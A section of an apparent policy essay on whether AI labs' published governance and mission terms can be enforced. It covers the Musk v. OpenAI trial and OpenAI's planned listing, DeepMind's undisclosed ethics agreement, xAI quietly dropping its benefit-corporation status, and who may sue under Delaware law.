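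The most useful evidence on the Foundation's powers was testimony. Kolter told the court that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also testified that nobody had pushed back. This weakens Weissman's claim, although Kolter did not say when or why the committee stepped in. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Readers of the published conditions can see that this is an odd description of a body with the power to stop a release.

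The documents did less to settle Musk's own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he admitted no contract set the terms of his gifts, and that he had relied on OpenAI's mission and corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he testified. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this. So a founding donor read the charter and still ended up in court over what OpenAI had promised. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" and described the case as a contest over whom to believe.

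The trial produced no ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged the charity. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours before finding, on May 18, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026).

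### The stock listing

A public listing would probably reveal more of the missing text than the trial did. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on June 8 that OpenAI had submitted a draft registration statement. The company said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). By December 1 OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

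The exhibits may therefore not become public for several more months. They would probably include the safety committee's contract and the Support and Services Agreement, because a company's contracts with its controlling stockholder are usually material. The listing could also change the terms. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after it.

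| Document | How its terms became public | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's internal rules | OpenAI offered them on request, then stopped | Details of the conflict-of-interest policy |
| Operating agreement (to 2025) | OpenAI announced the first investors' cap | Full text and details of the later caps |
| WilmerHale review | OpenAI published a summary | Full findings, if anyone wrote them down |
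| Microsoft contract | Press leaks; the companies' October 2025 announcement | Full text, including how the AGI panel works |
| OpenAI Group's charter | Filed with Delaware | Nothing |
| Attorneys general's conditions | California and Delaware published them | The documents they refer to |
| Safety committee's written consent and approval contract | Quoted or described in California's memorandum | Full text of both |
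| Support and Services Agreement | Described in California's memorandum | Full text |
| Foundation's warrant | OpenAI announced the trigger | Number of shares |
| Draft registration statement | OpenAI announced that it had filed one | The draft and its exhibits, until OpenAI files publicly |

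## Google DeepMind, xAI and whether published terms can be enforced

Anthropic and OpenAI still have the governance structures they describe to the public. Two other leading labs, Google DeepMind and xAI, had mission arrangements that lapsed. DeepMind's terms were never public. xAI filed both its terms and their removal with the state of Nevada, but almost nobody noticed the removal for more than a year.

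### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014. Press reports at the time said the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. DeepMind's leaders later confirmed that the board existed but would not say who sat on it, and neither company has published the board's membership or powers.

The rest of the story comes from journalism and books that rely heavily on unnamed sources. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. By that account, the ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a meeting of the ethics board at Musk's company SpaceX. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk came away with a very low opinion of the board.

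DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a nonprofit-like structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology, and that Google had ended the talks that year. Parmy Olson, who wrote the article, gave a longer account in her 2024 book *Supremacy*.

Public records would not have helped much, because DeepMind, as a British company, files its articles of association with a public register, but a side agreement with its parent need not appear there. Even a strong agreement might have been hard to enforce, because normally only the parties to a contract can sue over it, and after the sale Google owned DeepMind, the other party. Publishing the agreement would have shown researchers thinking of joining DeepMind, and officials inclined to trust it, how much the ethics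 board could do, though it would not have forced Google to grant DeepMind independence.

### xAI's change of status

Musk's company xAI was easier to check. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's online business register, gives xAI's formation date as March 9, 2023, and lists its articles of incorporation. The printout dates from April 14, about three months before Musk announced the company.

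xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of Delaware PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that its stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report based on state records. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. CNBC's report appeared in August 2025, fifteen months after the change. LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), a nonprofit that helped organize the Not For Private Gain coalition, says it found the change by searching xAI's corporate filings.

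Meanwhile, xAI's lawyers kept describing the company in court as a benefit corporation. The *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025), filed on May 22, 2025 in Musk's case against OpenAI, does so on its first page and twice more in the text. It describes xAI as a public benefit corporation suing to keep AI development safe "for all stakeholders and society at large". The lawyers may have been careless, since they say in a footnote that they left most of the previous version unchanged. But that version dated from November 2024, when xAI had already been an ordinary corporation for six months.

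OpenAI's lawyers also missed that xAI had given up its public benefit status. In counterclaims filed on April 9, 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of building a competitor for his own benefit and not humanity's, yet described xAI as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI had a strong reason to check, because evidence that Musk's company had abandoned its own public purpose would have supported its argument. In late August, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former employee described the company only as "a Nevada corporation".

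Losing the status probably had little effect on how xAI behaved, because the duties were loose and Musk controlled the company. In April 2026, after SpaceX had bought xAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created "some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI, Bloomberg Law reports. The loss of the status matters more as a test of public filing. People can learn from a state register that a company has changed its purpose, but only if someone checks the register again after the company's launch.

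### Who can take a company to court

Suppose someone does check, and concludes that a company is neglecting its mission. In most cases that person can't sue.

Delaware lets only stockholders enforce the PBC duty to balance profit against other interests. If the company is private, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of its shares. If its shares trade on a national exchange, they need 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, plaintiffs would need $30 billion in shares while the company is private, but only $2 million once it lists.

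So Anthropic's listing made a lawsuit much more feasible. Its shares began trading on November 19, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A small fund or a group of employees could now meet the threshold. OpenAI is still private, and was valued at $852 billion in May, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. At that value, a 2 percent stake would be worth about $17 billion, so only its largest investors or a big group of smaller ones could bring a case.

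A stockholder who sued would find it hard to win. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) that the duty to balance profit against other interests is so loose that directors could give profit a weight of 20 percent or 80 percent, and that Delaware's courts have offered no guidance on the right balance. OpenAI's charter shields directors from paying damages for getting it wrong unless they had a personal conflict of interest, so a stockholder has little financial reason to sue.

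Members of the public whom the mission is supposed to benefit have no claim, because under Delaware law the directors of a PBC owe no duty to people merely for having an interest in its public benefit. Stockholders who meet a $2 million threshold can sue, whether they want more profit or more safety.

Until 2020, Delaware required two thirds of the votes to end a company's PBC status. Now the board proposes the change and a simple majority of the voting shares can approve it, unless the charter requires more.

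At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent would be enough to win a stockholder vote on dropping PBC status if the charter treats this as a general matter. The board might not be much of an obstacle either. Four of its seven seats are nominally the Trust's, but the Trust fills only three of them by itself, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on the prospectus (Ortutay, 2026). The Trust nominates the fourth director, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that person's appointment or removal. If the fourth director sided with the three whom other stockholders elect, the board could propose dropping PBC status over the objections of the Trust's other three. A special provision in the new charter could prevent this.

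It isn't clear whether the old charter gave the Trust a veto over a change to Anthropic's public benefit. Fried and Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars, read the charter closely, but they say in their text that the Trust had no such veto and in a table in the same paper that it did. Even experts can evidently get confused by the document, which is a good reason to want more people to read it.

Different rules apply to the Trust itself. If a purpose trust's founding document names nobody to enforce it, a court can appoint someone. The company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce Anthropic's Trust, according to its lawyers. These are largely the people whose power the Trust is meant to limit. No state official routinely supervises the Trust the way an attorney general supervises a charity.

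An enforcer would also struggle to prove that the trustees had done anything wrong. According to Fried and Reiter, the Trust's purposes match the three interests that Anthropic's directors must balance, including stockholders' profits. A trustee who always favored stockholders could therefore claim to be following the Trust's terms.

OpenAI's Foundation has a narrower purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have authority over the Foundation because it is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California. Fried and Reiter think both could probably step in if the Foundation kept directors who ignored the mission, or if its safety committee failed to do its job, but find it unclear whether anyone else could sue the Foundation. Musk tried as a donor and lost because he had waited too long.

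The attorneys general may not use their authority. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard corporate law scholar whom Fried and Reiter cite, wrote in 2024 that attorneys general are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. They did spend more than a year on OpenAI's restructuring, which suggests they will make time for a case this prominent. Policing the Foundation's routine decisions for decades would be a much bigger commitment.

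### Mission guardians who do too little or too much

Many scholars doubt that these structures can withstand financial pressure, even when they are well worded. Tallarita argued after Altman's firing that AI companies need so much capital that creative governance will struggle to restrain the profit motive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, adds that employees who own stock will also push for profit. Ellen Aprill has a similar worry about OpenAI's directors.

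Fried and Reiter also warn that the people guarding the mission may do too much. They found only three companies whose investors let self-appointed guardians override them for a purpose sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's "social mission". This arrangement worked quietly for two decades, but in July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the license of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

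Boycotts, lawsuits and divestments by several American states followed, and Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when the board fired Altman partly over safety, but he returned to run the company and several safety-minded researchers left.

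Three companies are very few to generalize from, and the OpenAI comparison is the weaker of the two. The authors concede that the old board may have had other motives for firing Altman, and they say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper covers. Still, the Ben & Jerry's case is a reason to doubt that the main problem is a lack of enforceable rights. Its directors had written powers and sued their own parent company, which DeepMind could hardly have done, but they still failed to stop the sales.

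Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because stockholders can end it. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the trustees could push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". This limit is a benefit mainly to investors. Someone who wants the trustees to halt a dangerous but profitable project might want them to have more power. The paper acknowledges this drawback, and says regulators should not count on companies to install strong guardians voluntarily.

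Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen its 2025 terms. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he told Gioino. So even terms backed by two states may not be permanent, since the officials who enforce them can also agree to change them.

### What publication can do without a lawsuit

Publishing the text of a company's mission might seem to add little if hardly anyone can enforce it. Google published its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told her that Anthropic's Trust can hold the company to its mission only up to a point, because it may be unable to remove a majority of the directors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test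 to come when the public benefit gets expensive.

These are good reasons not to treat a published mission as a guarantee. But Gadinis could describe the limits of the Trust's power so precisely because Anthropic had filed its prospectus three weeks earlier, where a reporter could find the rule about the fourth director. Before that, people outside the company generally credited the Trust with a majority of the board, without qualification.

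An unpublished contract can undo a published power. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter said that certain board decisions might need either the vote of a director chosen by investors or the votes of 61 percent of the directors. The Trust's four seats out of seven came to only 57 percent. The charter left the list of these decisions to a private Investors' Rights Agreement, so Fried and Reiter could not tell how much power the Trust had lost. They wrote that, in theory, the Trust might have been unable to push through any major decision. Anthropic included an investors' rights agreement in the exhibits it filed in October.

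Publication also matters outside the courts. Fried and Reiter suggest that stockholders might hesitate to abolish the Trust during a real emergency for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Stockholders would have much less to fear if they could rewrite an unpublished agreement without announcing it.

Gadinis thinks this kind of pressure could be as powerful as Anthropic's formal safeguards, since a listed company has to keep answering investors' questions and wants their trust. That may be optimistic, because many of those questions will be about revenue, and investors who dislike the Trust may be pleased to learn that it is weak.

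The xAI case supports a more modest claim, that public filings can inform critics even when they don't restrain the company. Nobody stopped xAI from dropping its public purpose, and no source suggests that the news made it reconsider. But LASST used the filing to show that a company could give up its benefit status without telling the public, and concluded that making OpenAI a PBC would not be a robust way to keep its AI safe. Two months after CNBC's report, the attorneys general published conditions for OpenAI that went well beyond PBC status. They had already been negotiating for months, so the xAI case may not have influenced them. In DeepMind's case, critics had no document to learn from.
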